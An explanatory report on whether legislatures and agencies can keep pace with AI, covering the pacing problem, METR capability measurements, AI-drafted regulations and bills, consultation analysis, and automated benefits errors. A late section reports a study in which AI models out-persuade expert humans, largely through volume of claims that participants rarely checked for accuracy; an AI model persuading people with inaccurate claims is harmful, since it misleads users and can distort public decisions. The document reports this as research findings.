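# Can Society Keep Pace with AI in Law and Government?

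## What does it mean for a society to keep pace with AI?

Legislators have to regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies build and sell, and officials use the same kind of system in their own work, for instance to draft texts or assess claims. Most recent systems are based on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series, which learn from huge amounts of text and then produce or analyse text on request. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that let it carry out a task of several steps. Models can hallucinate, meaning that they present false content as fact. For example, a lawyer who asks for precedents may get a court case that does not exist.

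People often run two tasks together here. Governing the companies means deciding what a developer must test, disclose or hold back before it sells a model. The main instruments are statutes and rulemaking, the procedure by which a government agency writes binding regulations, usually with public comment. Governing the state's own use means deciding when a tax office or a court may rely on an automated decision, that is, a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. The usual safeguards are human review, in which an official can change or reject what a system proposes, and judicial review, a court's power to strike down an unlawful act of government. (Courts can review the regulations that agencies write for companies too.)

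A country can do well at one task and badly at the other. Strict rules for developers will not stop a welfare office from cutting off payments because of a faulty score, and a careful welfare office has no influence over what developers release. Regulators also have less access to information, because they have to get companies to share what they know, whereas an agency can, at least in principle, open its own files and switch off its own software.

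### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. In a 2011 book chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technologies were developing ever faster while the law was, if anything, slowing down, with gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow court cases. As a result, some problems remain under rules that no longer fit them, and others get no meaningful oversight.

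Andrew Askland summarises Marchant's evidence in his introduction to the volume that contains the chapter, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). For the speed of technology, Marchant pointed to exponential growth in computing power and DNA sequencing. For the law, one of his examples is an American clean-air statute. Congress tied its clean-up requirements to the ozone standard but didn't allow for changes in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The problem arose because the drafters overlooked a change they had ordered themselves, not because they failed to foresee an invention. A revision clause would have solved it without Congress having to act faster.

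Something similar happened with AI, though this time the drafters were surprised. Tekla Emborg recounts in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act addressed only systems designed for specific purposes, and that legislators were still fighting over general-purpose models in the last weeks of negotiation in 2023.

Rules normally trail inventions, so Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, reserves the term "pacing problem" for an unreasonable lag. Regulators ordinarily spend months or years drafting a rule, then publish the draft, take public comments and revise it before issuing the final version. Some of the delay is deliberate, because an early rule can stifle a useful product or waste effort on one that soon fails.

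The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980), is that people can easily steer a technology early in its life but do not yet know what its effects will be, and by the time they know, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only once people have deployed it at scale and built it into their social and economic life. Collingridge's case studies trace the later loss of control to entrenched positions, competition, lead times and scale. Margan describes companies that exploit this loss of control by growing quickly where the law is unclear or hostile, until they have too many users for a regulator to ban them. The strategy is nicknamed "Travis's law",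 after Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick.

The two ideas overlap, but they call for different remedies. Faster lawmaking would help a great deal with the pacing problem but much less with Collingridge's dilemma, since a parliament that could legislate overnight would still not know, in a technology's first year, what to forbid. Collingridge therefore put little weight on better prediction and advised people who must decide in ignorance to choose options that they can reverse and correct later. A benefits office, for example, might keep enough staff who can process claims by hand so that a manager can switch off faulty software the same afternoon. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reread his work with a focus on accountability. That matters a good deal for government, because the option to reverse a decision is of little use if nobody has the standing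 to demand it.

### Three speeds

"Pace" covers three separate rates: how fast AI capabilities grow, how fast institutions adopt AI, and how fast they adapt their rules to it.

Adoption has been quick, at least among firms and private users. In *AI v. the Law*, Long cites figures from Stanford's HAI institute showing that the share of survey respondents who reported using generative AI in at least one business function rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Using a model to write marketing emails would count, so the figure measures how widely AI is used, not how heavily firms depend on it. Among consumer products, Emborg notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years.

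Rules change more slowly, but counting only new statutes would exaggerate the delay, because agencies can also issue guidance and courts can apply old rules to new facts. Askland recalls a bolder proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi to give judges the authority to rework outdated statutes, but doubts that this fits the role of judges in most civil-law countries or that common-law countries would accept it. Marchant's remedies include expedited rulemaking, periodic mandatory reviews and sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. None of these helps much if the enforcing body has too few people to handle the cases, a limit that Long also raises.

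Which gap matters most depends on the task. In the state's own use of AI, the danger comes mainly from the gap between adoption and adaptation. A model can wrongly refuse people pensions only if a ministry uses it, and even a crude model in wide use can refuse thousands. For the companies, capability matters by itself, because a single developer or customer with a powerful enough model can do damage before anyone else adopts it.

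### How fast capability grows

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

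p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, because at t = h the chance is exactly one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, and agents typically finish several times faster than people do.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates to 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is almost six doublings in 29 months. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of at least 16 hours, but warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

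From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later measurements put the doubling time closer to four months. The change surprised even close observers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks left that could distinguish between strong models.

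The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the growth rate too. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, it found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's successors made the easier jump, which probably inflated part of the growth since 2023.

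The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, software can score the result, and METR compares the models to someone with little prior context, like a new hire. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* updated METR's evaluations in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and exponential growth continued for some capabilities. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

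Records from inside the companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on its researchers' real tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sets the bar at 80% reliability and calculates that agents reach it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with roughly four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Drafting a regulation or weighing a disability claim is much more like the companies' messy real tasks than the tasks METR tests. METR's horizon is therefore a poor forecast of how well a model would do an official's job,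 though it is a better guide to how quickly the companies' products are changing.

That change may be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

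The dispute over the exact rate matters less to lawmakers than one might expect. If a regulation takes three years to go from first draft to entry into force, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in that time, and one that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold. At either rate, a rule based on what models could do when drafting began will be out of date when it takes effect.

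### A test for keeping pace

If no legislature can pass laws as fast as companies release models, a more usable test of keeping pace is whether a society finds and corrects serious errors before they spread or become hard to reverse. The quantity to watch is time to correction, the time from the start of a harmful error until someone has both stopped it and put it right. An agency that patches its software in a day but takes four years to pay the refunds has a time to correction of four years.

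How quickly an agency needs to correct an error depends on the error. A week is soon enough to fix a city chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for the library, but it is a long time to leave a scoring program wrongly marking families as fraudsters, because every batch of letters adds new families and some of the earlier ones may be falling behind on rent. Collingridge's point about reversibility applies here, and an agency can act on it before it knows what will go wrong, for example by setting up a working complaints channel or giving a named official the authority to halt the system.

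Much of this needs no new law. A duty to give reasons for refusing a benefit, or to repay money wrongly withheld, applies no matter which model produced the decision. Legislators do have to act in Marchant's worse case, where nobody has the legal power to inspect a system or stop it. This happens more often with private developers than with government offices.

The measure counts only errors that somebody eventually finds, so an agency that never looks for errors will score very well. It also doesn't help with irreversible harm. Where a single failure could kill people, the checks have to come before anyone switches the system on.

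## How is AI already used to write laws and run government?

In most democracies, a new rule goes through roughly the same steps. Somebody decides the country needs it, officials or legislative staff draft it, outsiders comment or propose amendments, lawyers check the text, and an agency applies it. At least one government now uses AI at each of these steps, mostly to read, sort and write, while people still choose the policy and sign the result. Errors caught at later steps can take much longer to correct. A drafter who spots a wrong definition can fix it the same afternoon, but once the bill is law, fixing it requires another law.

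### Deciding what to change

Some governments use AI to search existing regulations for things to cut. In July 2025, Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up, to try to reduce regulation by a third. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the software scans regulations and guidance documents for text that an agency could streamline. The company also offers it for drafting new text with citations.

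A model can plausibly find two regulations that require the same form, and an official can confirm the overlap by reading both. It is much harder to tell from the text alone whether a safety inspection still prevents accidents. An agency gets as much credit towards Virginia's one-third target for repealing a useful inspection as for repealing a duplicate form, so the state could reach the target without improving its rules.

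A leaked 2025 presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the Trump administration, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations and to draft the paperwork, which lawyers would then edit. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, later noted that the wave of regulatory actions DOGE had expected that autumn had yet to appear. But the federal housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a tool of this sort called SweetREX, which runs mainly on Google's Gemini. Another article in Notice & Comment warns that agencies buy such systems under procurement rules that favour quick commercial deals, whereas rulemaking is supposed to be transparent.

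Individual legislators mostly use chatbots for research. Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, where many legislators have no office or paid staff, asked a model how other states protect the data they hold on residents. It pointed her to a Californian law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about its part in such efforts, and introduced a bill based on California's. This seems like a good way to use an unreliable tool, because she could check the lead before relying on it. Kent Roe, a South Dakota legislator who uses the chatbot Grok to improve his proposals, told News From The States that lawmakers have always borrowed text from other states and from lobbyists. But the legal scholar Ryan Calo warns in McQue's article that because models learn from existing laws, legislators who rely on them may copy past practice when they meant to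 depart from it.

### Drafting regulations

An American agency that wants to issue a regulation first writes a proposed rule. The document contains the regulatory text, which people will have to obey, and a preamble with the agency's reasons and evidence. For major rules, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft before the agency publishes it for comment. The agency then has to answer the main objections before it issues a final rule. Ascher (2026) notes that legal and policy experts usually do this work.

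The US Department of Transportation wants to use its own version of Gemini to do most of the work of writing regulations. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should produce a draft rule within 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. In December 2025, a presenter at a demonstration for more than 100 employees estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work.

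The presenter then asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got back a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the regulatory text, which is the only part that binds anyone. This makes the 80–90% figure hard to interpret, because preambles can be very long, and a model could write most of the words in a rulemaking without writing any of the regulatory text. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", but a court that reviews a rule looks there for the agency's reasoning.

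Zerzan's standard was "good enough". Whether that is reasonable depends on the rule. A clumsy sentence about filing deadlines does little damage, but the department also writes rules to prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions. The plan relies on experienced staff to catch the model's mistakes, but the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

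Since then, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has drawn up an AI policy for its staff. When they use AI for a final action document, a qualified and responsible employee has to review and validate the results. The department will also delete prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must save anything that counts as an official record elsewhere. A rulemaking lasts months. If a member of the public later finds a strange number in a preamble, officials can trace it to the model only if someone thought to save the exchange within a week. (The policy's header bears a date in late August 2026, but its effective date still reads "July XX", so it is unclear when the policy took effect, or whether it has.)

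It is also unclear how much the department uses Gemini for this. In January, an employee who had attended a briefing on the matter told ProPublica about one AI-drafted rule, which was for the Federal Aviation Administration and was still unpublished. The department doesn't seem to have labelled any rule published since then as AI-drafted. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

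In 2025, the United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office and announced that AI would make lawmaking 70% faster. Faster drafting alone is unlikely to save that much time, because the other steps in making a law also take time.

### Drafting bills in Congress

In Congress, members' staff write drafts with AI, and a separate office of lawyers has to repair them. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT and presented it as a first. By 2026 the practice was ordinary enough that a Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot.

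Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills. In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico described the strain on them, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, someone who has advised the lawyers on AI told him that they spend longer fixing AI-written bills than they would writing them from scratch.

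The mistakes are small, but they can change who benefits from a law and by how much. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. For someone with a marginal tax rate of 22%, a $1,000 deduction is worth $220, while a $1,000 credit is worth the full amount if the person owes that much tax. A grant also reaches people who owe none. Similarly, a bill that defines "state" as one of the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Models also get citations of existing statutes wrong. These errors are hard to spot in fluent text. Clumsy wording in an intern's draft gives a lawyer some idea of where the problems are, but a lawyer has to check a fluent draft line by line, which is probably why repairs take so long.

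The evidence that AI has increased the number of drafts is much weaker. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, but The Next Web points out that this covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress, when requests rose to 5,623, from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Over the first 13 months, they rose 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. Without the first 60 days of each period, requests fell about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616. Any extra work must therefore come mostly from more hours per draft, which a count of requests does not measure.

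Warren Burke, who now heads the office, was more cautious in testimony in March 2026. He was preparing for AI to add to the workload in the near term, and said that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. The office is small, and recently had 78 attorneys. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, asked for $18.4 million for fiscal year 2026. The office has hired many of its attorneys in the last few years, so their average experience has fallen by 22% since the 2019–2020 Congress, and 58% have less than ten years of service.

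So far the office seems to be doing its job. Politico found no case in which either chamber had voted on a bill written entirely by AI, though staff tend not to talk about their use of AI, so some may have gone unnoticed. Priestley worries about text that never reaches such an office, for example when a lobbyist hands a committee chair a chatbot-written amendment and it goes straight into the bill. She doesn't know of a case where this has happened. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, staff who draft with AI reportedly learn the issue less deeply. Over time, this may make it harder for them to explain to the lawyers what the member wanted.

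### Public consultations

Consultations produce more text than officials can comfortably read. When the British government reviewed its water sector in 2025, it received over 50,000 responses and used Consult, an AI tool that groups responses into themes. According to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that using Consult everywhere would save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

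The experts' 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses. Nobody can read a response that quickly, so they must have checked the themes or a sample of responses. If they took a random sample and spent a minute on each response, they would have read 1,320, or 2.6% of the total. That is plenty to estimate how often the tool files a response under the wrong theme. If the true rate were 10%, the estimate would be within about 1.6 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20.

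In a consultation, unlike an opinion poll, one engineer who explains why a proposed pipe standard will fail should count for more than a thousand people who dislike their water company. If only five of the 50,000 responses raise such a point, there is an 87% chance that a random sample of 1,320 contains none of them, so the experts would see it only if the tool had picked it out. Ruth Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, a British research body on Parliament, says that people still have to check whether the themes and the sentiment are accurate. The two hours and £240 that Consult took don't measure that accuracy. A fair test would have two officials sort the same responses without AI, then check whether the tool's results match theirs about as often as theirs match each other's.

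American agencies use similar tools. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. A legal complaint by a student advocacy group alleges that the Department of Education appears to have used AI to review comments and respond to them. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) cites the complaint in a memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. If the allegation is right, responding with AI is more troubling than sorting comments with it, because an agency could answer an objection that none of its staff had considered.

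AI also makes it easy to flood a consultation with machine-written submissions. Organised campaigns used to send thousands of copies of one letter, which officials could recognise and count as a single view. Now a campaign or a foreign government can ask a model for thousands of objections, each with different wording, tone and local detail, and submit them under invented names, so software that looks for duplicates won't find any. The time it took to write each letter used to limit how many different letters anyone could send, and that limit has almost gone. Officials who count opinions will get a false picture of what the public thinks, and those who try to read everything will fall behind, so genuine responses will wait longer or get less attention.

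A clustering tool helps with the second problem because it groups ten thousand variations on one objection under one heading. It makes the first problem worse if officials then report that ten thousand people raised the point. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests allowing each citizen one submission. This would stop most flooding, but it requires an identity check, which may put off an employee who wants to report something about the company under review.

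Rejecting submissions just because AI wrote them would be a mistake. Britain already has an AI tool for objecting to planning applications, and a resident who uses it to put a real complaint into proper form is using the consultation as intended. The abuse occurs when one person poses as many. Mass submissions lose much of their influence if officials judge each argument on its merits and ignore how many submissions make it, though someone still has to read them all.

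Opponents of a bill in parliament can propose huge numbers of amendments to delay it. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag likely filibusters, so that staff can compare the amendments' substance more quickly.

### Checking the text

In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool for finding mistakes in legislation, and it flagged a flaw in the gambling-tax rules. According to Stokel-Walker, the flaw allowed online casinos to avoid tax in 2026, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. Because the losses continue until parliament corrects the wording, catching the flaw while the bill was in committee would have saved much more than catching it after the law took effect.

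Language models are better suited to checking bills than to drafting them. A lawyer can decide within minutes whether a flagged clause is a problem, and if the tool misses an error, the bill is no worse than it would have been, as long as lawyers keep reading it themselves. The risk is false alarms. If a tool raises 200 warnings about every bill and only three are justified, lawyers will soon stop reading them. We can't tell from one success in Estonia how many false alarms the tool also raised.

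The lawyers of the US House already have a more modest checker, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. When it cannot place a change with confidence, it gives an error message, so a lawyer knows where to look. A chatbot in the same situation will often produce a plausible answer. The lawyers are also evaluating Copilot for legal research. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, finds it incongruous that members and interest groups can write bills with commercial AI while the lawyers who fix those bills can't use it. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. These notes are a sensible place to start because they aren't legally binding.

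In early 2026 the European Commission invited bids for multilingual chatbots that would help users understand the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A small company that relied on a wrong answer from such a chatbot might break the law without knowing it.

### The case that AI helps institutions keep pace

The best argument for AI in lawmaking is that legislatures have too few people who understand the subjects they legislate on. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that Congress's in-house research and budget bodies have lost 45% of their capacity since the mid-1970s. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reading of unclear statutes, which puts more pressure on Congress to write the details itself. Sanders and Schneier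 (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to help legislators write those details, and note that this needs no change in procedure, only one legislator or assistant who uses it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also sees potential for AI in policy research, oversight and institutional memory.

Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, requested an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, help the Congressional Research Service analyse legislative data. He told a House subcommittee that without such a platform, the library and Congress "will be left behind", according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

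The argument works better for research and checking than for drafting. Congress already has plenty of drafts. In the 2023–2024 Congress, the House lawyers prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced 10,564. Bills usually stall because of disagreement or a shortage of people who can judge whether they would work. Faster drafting doesn't resolve disagreement, and it may worsen the shortage by giving those people more to read. Lobbyists can also buy the same tools. If a trade association can produce fifty well-argued amendments in the time a committee aide takes to analyse five, the committee has fallen further behind even though everyone is working faster. A tool that helps the aide compare all fifty with existing law would be more useful to her than one that drafts more amendments.

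### Claimed and measured savings

Almost all the time savings that governments have announced are claims rather than measurements. The 20-minute draft is an official's expectation, and the 80–90% figure is an employee's recollection of a presenter's estimate. The Emirates announced their 70% figure at the start of the programme, before there was anything to measure. One congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI saves her three or four hours a week. That may well be true, but people are not very good at timing themselves, and she wouldn't see any extra hours that someone else spent on her drafts. The evidence on the other side is no firmer, because the claim that repairs take longer than drafting comes from a single anonymous adviser. Consult comes closest to a measurement, since the government reported the hours and cost of a real job, but it was assessing its own tool, and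 the 75,000 days figure is an extrapolation.

Even an accurate figure for one step says little about the whole process. Suppose that a step takes up a share d of the total time, that AI makes it s times faster, and that the errors it introduces cost extra repair time r, again as a share of the old total. Then

new time / old time = 1 − d + d/s + r

If a regulation takes 18 months and the first draft takes three of them, d is one sixth. Instant drafting with no errors would still leave 15 months. If fixing the AI's errors takes more than three months, the agency would have done better without AI, which is essentially the complaint about AI-written bills in the House. If the Emirates' claim of "70% faster" means that a law takes 70% less time, AI has to save time in steps that make up at least 70% of the process. For most laws, those steps would include consultation, review and debate, which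 take time partly so that people can object.

The House lawyers could settle part of this with fairly little effort by logging the hours they spend on each request and asking the member's office whether AI wrote the draft. They would ideally promise to keep the answer confidential, because staff are reluctant to admit using AI.

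## Why can an error in government do more harm than one in shopping or entertainment?

A mistake in a draft bill has to get past several people before it becomes law, but when software helps decide whether someone still qualifies for disability support, a mistake can take effect the same day. Shops and film services also automate choices about individuals, but most people soon forget a bad film suggestion.

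*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a case from West Virginia. A 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities received $130,000 through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. After a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, her funding fell to $72,000, which was too little for her to stay in her family home. The contractor didn't disclose which factors the algorithm used or give a reason specific to her. She sued, and the court found that the lack of transparency created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions.

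### Six points of comparison

The table compares a typical benefits decision with a typical film or product suggestion. The last column lists private systems that don't fit the contrast.

| Point | Benefits decision | Film or product suggestion | Private systems that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person leave? | Rarely, since only one office pays the benefit | Yes, within seconds | A platform that all of someone's friends or customers use |
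| Does force back the decision? | Yes. The state can deduct money and, in other fields, detain people | No | Evictions and debt collection, once a court agrees |
| What does one error cost? | Up to months of income, or a home | Cents, or the trouble of a return | A refused job or mortgage |
| How fast does it show? | Sometimes after months, and some people never learn that software was involved | Usually at once | A feed that slowly changes what people believe |
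| Does the decider owe reasons? | Usually, by law | Usually not | American lenders must explain why they refuse credit |
| Does one error hit everyone at once? | Yes, if one system serves the whole country | Yes | No contrast to begin with |

If a film service makes poor suggestions, people watch less, and the company can see the drop even if nobody complains. But when a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, the result appears in the office's figures as a saving. The office therefore depends on appeals to discover its mistakes, and people who are ill or don't know the rules often don't appeal.

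An error in government can do more harm because the government can often enforce a decision before anyone challenges it. A shop that believes a customer owes it $2,000 generally has to convince a court before it can take the money. A welfare agency can often deduct it from the person's next payment and leave them to object afterwards, as Australians found when the Robodebt scheme pursued them for money they did not owe.

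Reasons are useful because claimants often know the facts better than the office does. Someone who reads "your March income was $3,100" can reply that her employer paid two months' wages together, but if she reads only "your score is 71", she has nothing to correct. Katyal points out that private companies can often avoid the constitutional duties that bind the state, and that vendors may claim their algorithms as trade secrets. A government that buys decisions from such a vendor can owe people reasons it cannot give.

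Automation in any sector can produce errors that affect everyone at once, and an average error rate doesn't reveal this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 caseworkers handle 10,000 files each, and that each has an independent 1% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, one caseworker misreads it and gets 10,000 of the million files wrong. The chance that ten or more misread it is less than one in ten million. If a single program handles all the files and has the same 1% chance of misapplying the rule, the average is still 10,000 errors, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a million, which no appeals body could handle. However, engineers can fix a program once and, if it keeps good logs, find everyone the error affected, while a caseworker may go on misreading the rule for years.

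### A worked example

Suppose a film service and a benefits office each use a system that produces one million outputs, 1% of them wrong. (All the figures here are invented.) Each system then makes 10,000 errors. If a bad film suggestion costs the viewer $0.10 in wasted time, the total loss is $1,000. If a wrongly stopped benefit costs the recipient $2,000 in late fees, emergency borrowing and time spent on the appeal, the total is $20 million. The benefits office would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to one in two million to do as little damage as the film service.

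The $2,000 leaves out the missing income itself. With N outputs, an error rate e, a fixed cost c per error, a monthly benefit b, and m months until the office restores the payments, the loss is

L = N × e × (c + b × m)

If each person loses $1,000 a month and the office takes six months to correct an error, the missing income adds $60 million, for a total of $80 million. The office can halve the $60 million by correcting errors in three months, even if its software gets no more accurate. It can also repay the money later, but back payments don't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

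A film service could cause the same $20 million loss if it made 20 billion suggestions, with its error rate and cost per error unchanged. But that loss would be spread across 200 million mild annoyances, whereas the benefits office costs 10,000 people $2,000 each, and most of them had little to begin with. An agency that judges a system only by its total or average error will miss this difference.

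The example also leaves out how often caseworkers make the same mistake. If they wrongly stop 2% of benefits, a program that wrongly stops 1% halves the number of errors, and it may well be worth having if officials can find and fix its errors as easily as those of caseworkers. An agency can only argue this if it knows how often its own staff are wrong.

### Commercial systems with public effects

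A bad film suggestion does little harm, but companies also sell systems that can change what people think about public questions. Some of the harm from those systems falls on people who never used them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with methods registered in advance. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

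Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, 8.2 less than AI. The best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points, 5.6 less than AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics themselves and doing about eight hours of paid research, which was still 4.6 less than AI. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

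AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared, even though coaching had made no significant difference to how persuasive the debaters were. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

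On most of the six points, an error here is still like one in a film suggestion. Participants could leave after the second exchange, and no false claim harmed any of them much. But the errors weren't obvious, so a company can't rely on its users to report them, and if enough people vote on bad information, everyone is bound by the result.

The effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or an effect on donations. They had also paid people to spend a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation, which a campaign would struggle to get from ordinary voters. One chat is therefore unlikely to change many votes. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and the experiments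 don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The effect of recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see next, is harder to measure because users' choices also shape the recommendations. If someone's feed fills up with extreme videos, it is probably both because the software steered her towards them and because she kept clicking on them. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter by Cha on YouTube and polarisation, which covers both what engineers optimise the recommendations to promote and how users, institutions and political cultures respond. To separate the software's effect from that of users' choices, researchers would ideally change the feeds of a random group of users, which is difficult without the platform's help.

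The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to elections, public debate and children. These platforms must also undergo independent audits and offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

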